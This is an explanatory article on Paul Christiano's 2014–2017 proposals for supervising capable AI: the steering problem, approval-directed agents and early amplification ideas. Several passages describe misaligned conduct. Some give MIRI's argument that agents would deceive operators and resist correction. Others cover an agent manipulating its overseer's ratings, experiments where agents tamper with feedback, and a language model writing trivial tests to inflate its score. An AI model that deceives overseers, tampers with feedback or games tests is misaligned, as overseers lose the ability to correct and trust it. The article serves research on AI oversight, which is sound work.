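# Approval-directed agents and the first capability amplification proposals, 2014–2017

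## The problem of supervising capable machines as it looked in 2014

Approval-directed agents and capability amplification are two connected proposals for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) that is more capable than its human overseers. Paul Christiano developed both between 2014 and 2017, mostly in blog posts, beginning while he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. An approval-directed agent takes the action that it expects a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. Capability amplification is the problem of turning a weak system into a stronger one by combining many calls to it. The stronger system can then train a successor. Christiano then called the field "AI control". Most researchers now call it "AI alignment" and use "AI control" to mean containing models they do not trust.

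People train a machine by showing it right answers or scoring its attempts, which works as long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. Once a system plans better than its overseers do, some actions that turn out badly will look fine to them and some right ones will look wrong, so their judgments provide less and less information for training.

### Policies, labelled examples and rewards

A policy is a rule that maps what a program has observed to what it does. In a program that handles one person's email, the policy determines, from the messages and history so far, whether to archive the newest message, draft a reply, or leave it alone. The policy could be a ten-line filter that the owner typed in, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers that nobody chose by hand. Machine learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by adjusting such numbers automatically.

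One method uses labelled examples. The owner sorts a thousand messages into "urgent", "can wait" and "junk", and each message x with its label y is one example. Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, written in 2014 and abridged for republication in 2018, defines the learner's task as predicting the label of a new point x′ after seeing a sequence of pairs (x, y). The owner has to know the right answer every time. A program trained this way learns to sort as its owner does. It can average out the owner's slips, but it has no other way to learn to sort better.

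Reinforcement learning asks less of the owner. Each evening the owner types in a number from 0 to 10 for how well the program handled the day's mail. That number is the reward. The learner acts, receives rewards from time to time, and adjusts its policy so as to make their discounted sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward tomorrow is worth nine-tenths of the same reward today, and one ten days off is worth about a third. Accepting a lower reward today can increase the sum if it leads to higher rewards next week, so a learner that does well by this measure will often act as though it were following a plan.

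Suppose a program handles its owner's email and receives a reward each day, in the form of a score from the owner. The score shows how good the day was, but not which of two hundred actions made it good or what would have been better. The program has to find that out by varying its behaviour and keeping whatever raises the score. This is useful because it may discover ways of handling mail that the owner would never have thought of, but it is also risky because the score reflects only what the owner notices. If the program answers friends promptly and archives complaints unread, the owner sees a calm inbox and gives a high score, even though the algorithm is working as designed.

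### Why a slightly wrong goal looked dangerous

In 2014 worries of this kind moved from a small circle into public view. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the publication that year of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and notes a turn toward technical research. Most of that research treated advanced AI as an agent with a goal, which ranks possible outcomes and picks the actions that lead to the highest-ranked one it can reach. In this view, making AI safe is largely a matter of writing down the right ranking.

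The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing mostly mathematical work on AI safety, set out the reasoning in its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein noted that artificial agents would not share human evolutionary history, so there was no reason to expect them to have human vices or a human sense of fairness. Nearly any goal, however, is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would have an incentive to acquire resources that people are using. People would object, which would give the agent a further incentive to deceive its operators and to resist attempts to change or debug it. Soares and Fallenstein drew three tasks from this: building agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and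 ensuring that agents cooperate while their programmers correct inevitable early mistakes.

A *slightly* wrong goal could be much worse than a right one for two reasons. The first is that capable systems search more widely. Suppose the email program's goal is "no unanswered messages". A weak program sends curt replies. A very capable one compares far more ways of reaching an empty inbox, including ways of making people stop writing. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is that its best option by the stated measure is one the owner would not want. The second reason is that the error may be hard to correct. An owner who is about to rewrite the goal would prevent the agent from achieving the current one, so a capable agent would have reason to hide the defect. This second reason seems to matter more, because a slightly wrong goal would only be a nuisance if owners could always notice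 the error and repair it.

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that rewards would get around the difficulty. An agent that maximizes a reward computed from its own observations does best by seizing control of the channel that delivers them. They thought that punishing it for trying would only give it an incentive to placate the programmers until it had gained a decisive advantage. The alternative is to define the goal in terms of the world itself, and they showed that this is hard even for a goal as simple as maximizing the amount of diamond in the agent's surroundings. The programmer can define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, but the agent may model the world using quantum physics, without representing atoms explicitly. Someone would then have to specify which parts of that model correspond to atoms.

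The case had little empirical support in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein's main example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that varies and selects candidate designs) to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment showed that a search in the real world can exploit things its designers left out of their model. But no agent in it deceived anybody or resisted repair, and the case for those steps rested on argument.

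In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Christiano) presented a version of the argument with weaker premises. It listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It traced two of them, side effects and reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designer did not intend), to a wrong objective function, the formula a system is trained to optimize.

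### Describing how to find out what is good

Even if nobody can write down the right goal, it may be possible to write down a procedure for finding it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this approach indirect normativity and presents it as a response to the fact that "we may not know what we truly want". A direct specification for the email program would be a list of rules, such as answering family within the hour and never accepting a meeting before ten. An indirect one might tell the program to handle the owner's mail in the way the owner would endorse after reading all of it and thinking for a week, and leave the program to work out what that involves. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Indirect normativity*, the procedure usually refers to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The best-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated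 volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, gave the idea a compact form. A person's preferences can probably be described by a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible world, but the person does not know U and it may have no simple specification. So let

U(w) = the score this person would give to world w if they could first think it over under ideal conditions.

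A powerful AI should then take the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected value of U given that the AI does a. Christiano added that this expression is not fully defined, since nobody has settled how to interpret "given that the AI does a". That is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and he proposed to handle it in the same indirect way, by leaving the AI to work it out.

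Under this definition, people don't have to know their own values. But the input w is an entire world with its whole future, so the imagined judge must be able to assess all of that, and the AI must predict the verdict of a reflection that will never take place. Because the agent still pursues a goal, a slightly wrong description of the reflection gives it a slightly wrong U, and the argument about wrong goals applies unchanged.

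Christiano had met these difficulties when he tried to write such a goal down precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not consider the result an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions, a standard he called "not terrible". In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, dated 19 December 2014, Bostrom granted that the best candidates, including coherent extrapolated volition, might be very difficult to implement, and he looked for less ideal ones that would be easier. Earlier that month, Christiano had proposed that the imagined judge should rate single actions instead of worlds.

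### Who wrote, who paid and who answered

Christiano's 2012 formalization appeared on his blog Ordinary Ideas. In May 2015, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published a record of a conversation with him that listed him as a PhD student in Berkeley's Theory of Computing Group. He finished his doctorate, in learning theory, in 2017 and went on to alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him on the podcast AXRP in 2021. By then Christiano was defining an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its user wants. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier used "aligned" to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano's definition does not specify which outcomes are good, and the posts of 2014 to 2017 can be read as the path from the earlier definition to his.

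Most of those posts appeared on a second blog, hosted on Medium and devoted to AI control. Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, carried copies. The front page of the Arbital copy, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts under the description "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute. People discussed the posts in comments and on two forums, LessWrong and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

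The Future of Life Institute's record of Christiano's grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), lists a small recommended amount, $50,000. The grant came from a 2015 program that, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, awarded about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Christiano's summary of the project is a fair outline of what he did next. He argued that human control of every decision is safe but becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves, while letting a system pursue a goal autonomously is cheap but dangerous if the goal is wrong. He proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator *would have done* if involved. The two obstacles he named were that the system might predict the operator incorrectly and that the operator might face domains too complex to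 reason about unaided.

The same program funded Fallenstein's work at MIRI, whose researchers answered Christiano most persistently, chiefly Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor. They doubted, among other things, that anyone could align systems built with present-day machine learning. He and MIRI had earlier disagreed about how much people must understand before they hand work over to machines. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory first, just as chess programming needed the idea of searching a tree of moves before anyone could justify a practical shortcut. They chose problems that they thought nobody could safely delegate, since an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for designing safeguards against deception. Their list included decision theory, which Christiano proposed to leave to the AI. In his forum post *The steering problem*, he complained that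 safety research moves too quickly from the broad question to narrow ones, such as what kind of reasoning process trusts itself. MIRI's objection is a strong one, because delegation on this scale needs an assistant that people can already trust. In December 2014 Christiano sketched an answer, which was to begin with simple agents and simple overseers, strengthen both in parallel, and make each change with the help of the assistants built so far. The plan depends on the early overseers recognizing which changes are improvements.

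### Principal posts and papers, 2014–2018

Christiano republished many of the posts in 2018, some with edits and added notes, so a republished post may include views from after its original date. The dates below for other writers' texts come from LessWrong's topic page *Iterated Amplification*.

- 2014: "The steering problem", on how to turn human-level abilities into a program as useful as a well-motivated human.
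- 1 December 2014: "Approval-directed agents", on choosing actions by the overseer's expected rating.
- 21 December 2014: "Approval-directed bootstrapping", on using the agent to make its own overseer smarter.
- February 2016: ALBA, short for "algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization", the first explicit procedure.
- June 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with five co-authors.
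- By March 2017: "Directions and desiderata for AI control", which the *MIRI March 2017 Newsletter* summarized under reliability and robustness, reward learning, and deliberation and amplification.
- 19 May 2018: Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal".
- 1 July 2018: "Paul's research agenda FAQ", by Alex Zhu.
- 29 October 2018: Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018), the sequence that gathered the earlier posts, among them "Humans consulting HCH" and "Capability amplification", and put "AI alignment" in place of "AI control" in the title of the 2017 "Directions and desiderata".
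- 30 November 2018: Ajeya Cotra's exposition "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", as reposted in that sequence.

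## The steering problem and what it asked for

In 2014 Christiano tried to state the problem precisely without assuming that the solution would be a goal. Suppose researchers have reproduced human cognitive abilities, and a programmer can use them as black boxes, sending in inputs and reading outputs without relying on how they work inside. The steering problem, as Christiano called it, is whether the programmer can write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

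The full 2014 text of *The Steering Problem* also includes Christiano's replies to objections and a survey of approaches. The abridged LessWrong version, dated 13 November 2018, stops after the definitions and adds his note that later posts had superseded most of the original.

### Running a conference

Christiano's example is a capable AI whose job is to run an academic conference. It can already predict, plan and reason. The difficulty is getting it to use those abilities as a good organizer would, and he considered three ways to do this.

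The first is to write down exactly what makes a conference good. The requirements are many and varied, and most organizers have never had to spell them out. A specification might cover attendance, cost and talk quality but omit whether newcomers met anybody, and the AI would then have no reason to spend money on helping them meet people.

Another option is to have the AI imitate successful organizers. It could never outperform them, and Christiano expected it to do worse unless someone also explained which features of their behaviour mattered and why. An imitator might copy the length of the coffee breaks without learning that a good organizer extends one when a discussion is going well. He also pointed out that predicting a person accurately is a superhuman skill. If Alice does whatever she thinks Bob would do, she can do worse than she would using her own judgment, however clever Bob is.

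The last option is to tell the AI to maximize people's satisfaction with the conference, which requires somebody to measure it. A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost. If the evaluation were superficial, such as a form handed out at the closing reception, the AI would optimize for scores on the form, and it might raise them more by serving generous drinks beforehand than by improving the talks.

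A committee can mostly avoid these difficulties by giving the job to a person who cares about the outcome. Christiano argued that nobody knew how to get the same result from a machine, even one with all of that person's abilities. He could define what it means to predict or plan well, but not what it means to be as useful as possible.

He thought this gap could shape society. Given a box with human-level abilities, people could probably build autonomous corporations that were very good at maximizing growth, because growth is easy to define. If the box were cheaper than human labour, such firms could displace ordinary ones. They might then pay people to protect them, or campaign for policy changes, and become hard to remove even after they stopped serving anyone's interests.

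### The black boxes

To make the question precise, Christiano picked a particular human, Hugh, and defined what makes a box "Hugh-level" at several tasks. Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer, so if his input is raw camera data, he can display it as a picture.

- A question-answerer takes a statement and returns a probability. The statement may be in ordinary language ("Will a third party win the US presidency in 2016?") or concern the output of a given program. The box is Hugh-level if its judgments are never *predictably* worse than his. It may be unlucky on a question, but nobody should be able to tell in advance where it will do worse.
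- A function-learner sees labelled examples and predicts the next label. It is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of examples, its next guess is on average at least as good as his.
- A reinforcement learner acts and collects rewards. It is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as his.
- A box with unlimited computation runs any algorithm in a single step. Christiano called this a degenerate case. Such a box is, in a sense, Hugh-level at every precisely stated task.

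Even with the last box's unlimited computation, a program that went through every possible plan for the conference would still need a formula for ranking them, which the organizers don't have. They could simulate a good organizer only if somebody supplied an accurate enough description of one. Christiano admitted that, apart from an exact copy of human behaviour, he knew of no precisely defined ability that would make the problem easy.

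### What it means to be as useful as Hugh

Christiano's definition of usefulness avoids having to say what a good conference is. Let H be a box that simulates Hugh, or consults him remotely, and takes as long to run as the Hugh-level boxes do. A project to accomplish some task X may use as many copies of H as it can afford. One project might have thirty copies reading submissions, five negotiating with hotels and another checking the budget. A program P is as useful as Hugh for X if people can efficiently convert every such project into one that uses P. In symbols:

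for every project Π that accomplishes X using H, there is an efficient way to construct a project Π′ that accomplishes X using P, with cost(Π′) not much greater than cost(Π).

Cost here includes time, computation, other resources, human labour and significant side effects. The 2018 version uses the phrase "more useful than Hugh", but a program that ties with Hugh also passes. Informally, P is as useful as Hugh overall if it passes for the tasks people care about most.

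One reader of the 2018 version asked why the definition covers every project, when it might be enough for P to accomplish X somehow. Christiano replied that this is the usual way to compare usefulness in computer science. Knowing that a way to use P exists doesn't help a person who can't find it. Under his definition, anyone who has worked out how to do X with Hugh has also worked out how to do it with P. Another reader, Chantiel, objected to counting only the most important tasks, since a program might slightly improve the music a person listens to but destroy their ability to enjoy comedy. The clause on side effects seems to exclude that case, though someone has to decide which side effects are significant.

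The definition counts human labour as a cost, so it also rules out the obvious safe answer of having people make the decisions while machines assist. Christiano thought that arrangement was appropriate while AI remained limited. Later, a million people might have to oversee a billion or a trillion human-level machines, or engineers might have to review individual Google searches while users waited. Some overseers would be like a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists. Oversight would be hardest for decisions about how to think, such as what to look up or which question to work on next, because machines would make these constantly and very fast. Christiano expected that, without coordination, more autonomous operations would outcompete those that kept people involved.

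He offered two readings of "well-motivated". In the everyday sense, Hugh is motivated to help the user's project succeed. The other reading avoids the word by requiring the program to match Hugh *whoever Hugh is*. A lazy person and a devoted one may have the same abilities, so a programmer with boxes at that level has to match the devoted one. The second reading is cleaner, and nobody has to define good motives to state the problem.

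The program must be as useful as Hugh whatever Hugh's abilities, so more capable black boxes must yield a more useful program. Above human level there is no Hugh to compare with, so Christiano asked instead for a system that works toward its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities. His later demand that safe systems be competitive grew out of this test.

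### What the clean definitions leave out

Christiano acknowledged that real AI research produces complicated sets of related abilities "with rich internal structure and no simple performance guarantees". He modelled these abilities as boxes with exact guarantees so that work could begin before they existed. He expected many solutions to be inapplicable and all of them to be incomplete, but thought it too large a leap to conclude that nothing learned from reliable components would apply to messier ones.

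That seems a reasonable defence of starting there, but the guarantees leave out a good deal. A learned system can match a person on average and still fail badly on inputs that no person would find difficult. A follow-up post, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, makes it possible to see how much room there is for this. In episodic reinforcement learning (RL), the learner goes through a series of separate episodes and receives one reward for each. Christiano called an algorithm A competitive with a fixed policy X if, for every sequence of episodes, A's total reward is almost as large as X's would have been. The shortfall is the regret:

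regret = (total reward of X) − (total reward of A).

"Human-level" then means competitive with a particular human. In the email program of 2014, each day could be an episode scored from 0 to 10. If Hugh would have scored 8 a day for a thousand days, his total is 8,000. An algorithm that scores 7,920 has a regret of 80, or 1 percent. It may have been slightly worse than Hugh every day, or matched him on 990 days and scored zero on the other ten. The definition does not distinguish between these cases, though what the program did on those ten days could matter a great deal.

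Christiano regarded episodic reinforcement learning as an especially hard and important case of the steering problem. Almost any algorithm that performs well across a range of real-world environments could also do well at episodic tasks, so assuming an episodic learner requires little beyond assuming a capable algorithm. The dangers of this ability are also the most immediate, because a good learner could probably acquire resources and influence, and nobody knew how to make it use them as its owners would like. He made one assumption that looked optimistic, that the learner maximizes reward within each episode and ignores effects on later ones.

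The definitions also cover only a box's output, not how the box produces it. In his forum post announcing the document, Christiano noted that researchers might introduce unwanted goal-directed behaviour while building human-level abilities, either by accident or because it is the easiest way to build them. The steering problem takes those abilities as given, whether or not this has happened. He used humans as an example of the danger. Their goals would be very hard to identify by examining the brain, and some are far from the evolutionary pressures that produced them. A person given a task that doesn't serve those goals may pursue something else. He suggested studying lower-level boxes, such as one that learns as well as a human who spends only 500 milliseconds on each example, but left this for later.

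### Christiano's own review

Christiano became more optimistic about the steering problem soon after stating it. In *Recent AI safety work* he wrote that his optimism mostly meant the problem "fails to capture the hardest parts of AI safety". He suspected that the remaining parts depended on which techniques were used to build AI. He had begun to consider deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but called it very improbable that such networks would lead to human-level AI. His later work took that possibility much more seriously.

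*The state of the steering problem* reviews the options by type of ability. For a box that answers any precisely posed question as well as a human, Christiano thought he had a reasonable candidate solution, but it was hard to test, hard to adapt to more realistic abilities, and relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations. For predictors, he had a solution that people could test thoroughly, and they could train the predictor directly on the predictions that mattered, but the predictor had to be very powerful. For reinforcement learners and supervised learners (which learn from labelled examples), he had something "superficially plausible" and little idea whether it would work. This last verdict is the least encouraging of the three and the most important, because he said a solution here would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions.

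All three solutions needed favourable conditions. Christiano assumed that a learner's errors were very small, that they came mostly at the start, or that no small set of decisions was "make or break". In the email example, this means assuming that the ten bad days are harmless. He asked for algorithms that could survive a modest number of failures at the worst possible moments, and warned that many AIs might fail at the same time. A learner might also begin pursuing a goal other than reward at a key moment.

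The review also uses "black box" in a second sense, for methods that treat *human judgment* as a black box. These methods define the right behaviour only by what people would do or say under suitable conditions, so a judgment is a mistake if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. Choosing the action an overseer would most approve of is one example. A "white box" method would look at how the person reached the judgment to work out what they really wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, models behaviour as the pursuit of a goal disturbed by noise and error, and tries to recover the goal.

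Christiano found white-box methods intuitively more promising. An AI built on a black-box method might in some sense know that people were making a mistake and still not care. But he could not see how to make a white-box method work even in principle. Even with a perfect model of a person and unlimited time to think, he did not know what algorithm could classify a particular utterance as an error. As a severe test of any such method, he asked whether it could create a good world if its operators were simulations of young children who never aged, or a dog. If a method fails for them, it is unclear why it should work for adult humans. His own solutions postponed this question, and he described them as in some sense an evasion of it.

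### Readers' objections

When the abridged version appeared in 2018, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, commented that the argument also had to assume either that AI systems are unlikely to pose a great threat before they reach human level, which he mostly believed, or that the solutions also work for weaker systems. Christiano's post on episodic reinforcement learning partly answers this, since he noted there that one can pose the problem for abilities that are subhuman in some respects and superhuman in others. He did not show that a solution for one level would work at another.

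Rafael Harth, another reader, could not see how the problem connected to the posts that followed it. The steering problem starts from a finished system with human-level abilities, whereas iterated amplification trains a system from scratch. Ben Pace agreed about the difference but defended the post as the first thing that had made Christiano's motivation clear to him. As Pace understood it, people will be able to build AI that solves well-defined tasks, but being useful is not a well-defined task. Harth seems to be right about the difference. A method that controls how a system learns can prevent some failures that a programmer given a finished system can only try to work around.

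A year later, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Pace raised a more basic difficulty for any approach centred on usefulness. In most engineering, a badly built product breaks or does something stupid, but a powerful AI built slightly wrong may search for weaknesses in its own safeguards and hide them until it can exploit them. Pace compared this to a prison whose guards begin watching the inmates at work in one office block. The work there improves, but the inmates dig their tunnel from a different block. Similarly, understanding a system better can make it more useful without making it secure.

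Shah replied that it would be better never to build a system that works against its overseers, because security is so difficult. One route would be to solve the problem for small increases in intelligence and have each generation of systems help design the next. That would still require very low failure rates, since a random fault could produce an adversary that is hard to correct. Shah assumed that AI would improve gradually, and expected to be much less optimistic if convinced otherwise.

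## Agents that do what their overseer would approve of

Christiano published his alternative to goals on 1 December 2014, in a post that survives in full as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An AI agent called Arthur works for Hugh, who now acts as its overseer. Arthur chooses every action by one rule:

estimate the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and take the action with the highest expected rating.

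Suppose Arthur handles Hugh's email and a complaint arrives. Arthur predicts that Hugh, if he spent an afternoon reading the correspondence, would score archiving the complaint at 0.2, sending a short apology at 0.6 and forwarding the complaint to him at 0.9, so Arthur forwards it. Hugh scores only the action, whereas the judge in indirect normativity had to score whole worlds.

Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents while, in Christiano's example, relaxing on the beach. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would say if he had more time than a real overseer could spare, along with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

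The rule limits Arthur to actions that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make. If Hugh would miss the point of the best chess move even after hours at the board, Arthur would play a weaker one, even if it had found the best. Christiano suggested raising this limit by having Hugh judge smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines to explore. If Hugh could think hard about each of billions of small choices, the resulting system could be much smarter than he is. Christiano also expected Arthur to help Hugh judge, which would raise the limit further.

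### Three advantages and how far they hold

The first advantage Christiano claimed is that the overseer can be much simpler. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up on Arbital about a year later, Christiano argued that an overseer who rates actions needs to know only what the AI knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Arthur's evidence points to box A. An ideal judge might eventually learn where the diamond is, but Hugh doesn't need to. If Hugh has at least Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think, Arthur does just as well by predicting Hugh's verdict as by predicting where the diamond is.

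The imagined deliberation can also be short. Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. A few hours of thought are unlikely to have either effect. Still, a capable AI may know a great deal, and the argument doesn't show how Hugh could learn it all.

Another advantage is that programmers lock in very little. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct it, and Christiano thought the same could happen with a bad decision theory or a bad prior (the probabilities an agent starts from before it sees any evidence). An approval-directed agent can leave such questions open until they come up, and then do whatever Hugh would approve of. Likewise, if Hugh would approve of Arthur shutting down when told to, Arthur shuts down, even if it predicts that it could serve Hugh better by continuing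 to run.

The definition of Hugh is fixed, at least at the start, and Christiano conceded that a mistake in it could be dangerous. If programmers accidentally specified some other intelligent overseer, that overseer would approve of actions that looked reasonable to the real Hugh, so that he wouldn't notice the error and fix it. Christiano thought a botched definition was far more likely to describe nobody in particular. Arthur can also change its overseer if Hugh approves. A later reader considered this a weakness, because a manipulator would have to persuade Hugh only once to hand over the role. Christiano's preference for gradual changes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

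He also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully, with mistakes making them inert instead of hostile. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, and Hugh soon notices. Unlike an agent with a wrong goal, Arthur has reason to hide the error only if Hugh's ratings favour hiding it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, it simply can't use all its intelligence.

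This seems right for errors that come from laziness or noise, but it is less convincing when the ratings are consistently biased. If Hugh gives high marks to plans that sound confident, a weak Arthur will write confident plans, but a very capable one may find a disastrous plan that sounds better than any good one.

### Three ways to program the rule

As in the steering problem, Christiano assumed that a black box already provided the hard-to-build capabilities, and asked how a programmer could use it to define approval.

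The easiest box to work with answers questions in ordinary language. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate action a on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program repeats the question for every action and takes the action with the highest expected rating. To use a more powerful overseer, the programmer only has to rewrite the question.

The box at the other extreme assigns probabilities only to exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". A programmer would have to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. Christiano had written such definitions and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that one could make any progress with so little. He expected real systems to fall between these two cases and share some human concepts but not all.

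A third box learns only from labelled examples. Christiano called this case even harder and felt less comfortable with it. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences: observation[T], what its sensors record at time T, and approval[T](a), the rating that action a deserves at time T. It then repeats these steps:

1. At time T, take the action a with the highest expected approval[T](a).
2. Move the clock on by one and record observation[T+1].
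3. If Hugh wishes, let him enter a value approval[t](a′) for any time t and any action a′.
4. Update the model and start again.

In the third step, Hugh can also rate actions that Arthur didn't take. After Arthur archives the complaint, Hugh might enter 0.2 for archiving it and 0.9 for passing it on.

### Why Arthur should not manipulate the ratings

A clever Arthur will eventually learn that approval[T](a) stands for whatever Hugh types in later. Christiano compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that acts to maximize its predicted reward. AIXI would try to take control of its rewards, but Christiano expected Arthur not to try.

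A reader doubted this, because Arthur looked like an AIXI that plans only one step ahead. Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating in two ways. It determines which rating counts, and it may also change how Hugh rates everything. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only the first. In his example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y higher than X by 0.1. With some numbers filled in:

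| | If Arthur does X | If Arthur does Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh's rating of X | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hugh's rating of Y | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A reward maximizer expects 0.7 from doing X and 0.6 from doing Y, so it does X. Arthur instead compares the two ratings within each column. The expected rating of Y is 0.1 higher whatever probability Arthur assigns to doing X, so Arthur does Y.

The argument fails if manipulation changes the order of Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur can do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. Hugh would give 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to the hack, but a hacked Hugh would reverse the two numbers. If q is the probability Arthur assigns to its carrying out the hack, then

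expected rating of doing nothing = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q

expected rating of the hack = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q

Arthur chooses the hack whenever q is above one half, so he hacks Hugh if he expects to and otherwise leaves him alone. Christiano granted that it was hard to know which would happen. He relied more on two other protections, which were to make each action too small to contain a whole takeover and to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did *not* happen. Even so, he wouldn't have used the method where the stakes were high.

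Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built an algorithm on the idea of rating actions the agent did not take. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its own policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. If tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the increase goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so on average it favours no action. They proved that the expected update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

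They tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. Movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could improve its apparent score by pushing them. A standard reinforcement learner tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that maximized approval one step at a time tampered in 18 percent. It moved blocks that it came across but didn't go looking for them. When the two actions were drawn separately, tampering fell to 6 percent, the same as for an agent trained on rewards that nobody could alter. A neural network, not a person, supplied the ratings. The proof covers only tampering that shifts all ratings equally, which corresponds to action X in Christiano's example. It doesn't cover the hack that changes Hugh's preferences.

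### Crossing a bridge

Even if Hugh is honest, he can mislead Arthur by rating actions on a poor scale. If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings exactly, Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. Arthur is usually uncertain, so the size of the differences between ratings matters.

Christiano's example is a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing under it. Arthur also thinks that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, then

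expected rating of crossing = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

expected rating of a detour = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across because crossing is very probably the best action. On the scale, a wasted half hour and a fatal fall are equally bad mistakes.

One remedy is to make ratings reflect how bad the outcomes are. Suppose Hugh gives 0 to a fatal crossing, 0.995 to a needless detour, and 1 to a safe crossing or a detour that avoids a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but detouring now has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur detours. This works only if the penalty for needless caution is small. If Hugh gave a needless detour 0.98, the expected rating of detouring would be about 0.980, and Arthur would cross again.

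The other remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Hugh then approves of crossing only if Arthur *knows* that the bridge is safe, even if Hugh himself knows it is. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. Either is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano thought Hugh should sometimes require Arthur to ask the real Hugh, even when Arthur already predicts his answer correctly. Arthur will then also ask when it is confident but wrong.

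### Whether approval is just another goal

Several readers thought Christiano's agents still had goals, because a program that loops over actions and picks the one with the highest score is maximizing something. One asked in what sense doing what another agent likes isn't a goal. Another argued that Christiano had only moved the difficulty of specifying human values, because Hugh can't say whether Arthur should move its foot a little to the left unless he knows what the movement is for. Christiano agreed that Hugh must reason about his own aims and that Arthur must predict the result, and he had meant to move the difficulty into those predictions.

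Arthur's incentives seem more important than whether to call its rule a goal. An agent that maximizes its *total* approval over time would have the familiar dangerous incentives. In a deliberately facetious example, Christiano imagined an agent that accepts a rating of 0 while it builds a second AI to give it high ratings from then on. Arthur has no reason to do this, because it ranks today's actions only by today's ratings. It can still carry out a long plan, as long as Hugh sees the value of each step.

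Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested how much this difference matters in training. They described Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar conceptual target. Their method rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. When the model was trained on the same rewards one step at a time, its score was lower but it wrote better code.

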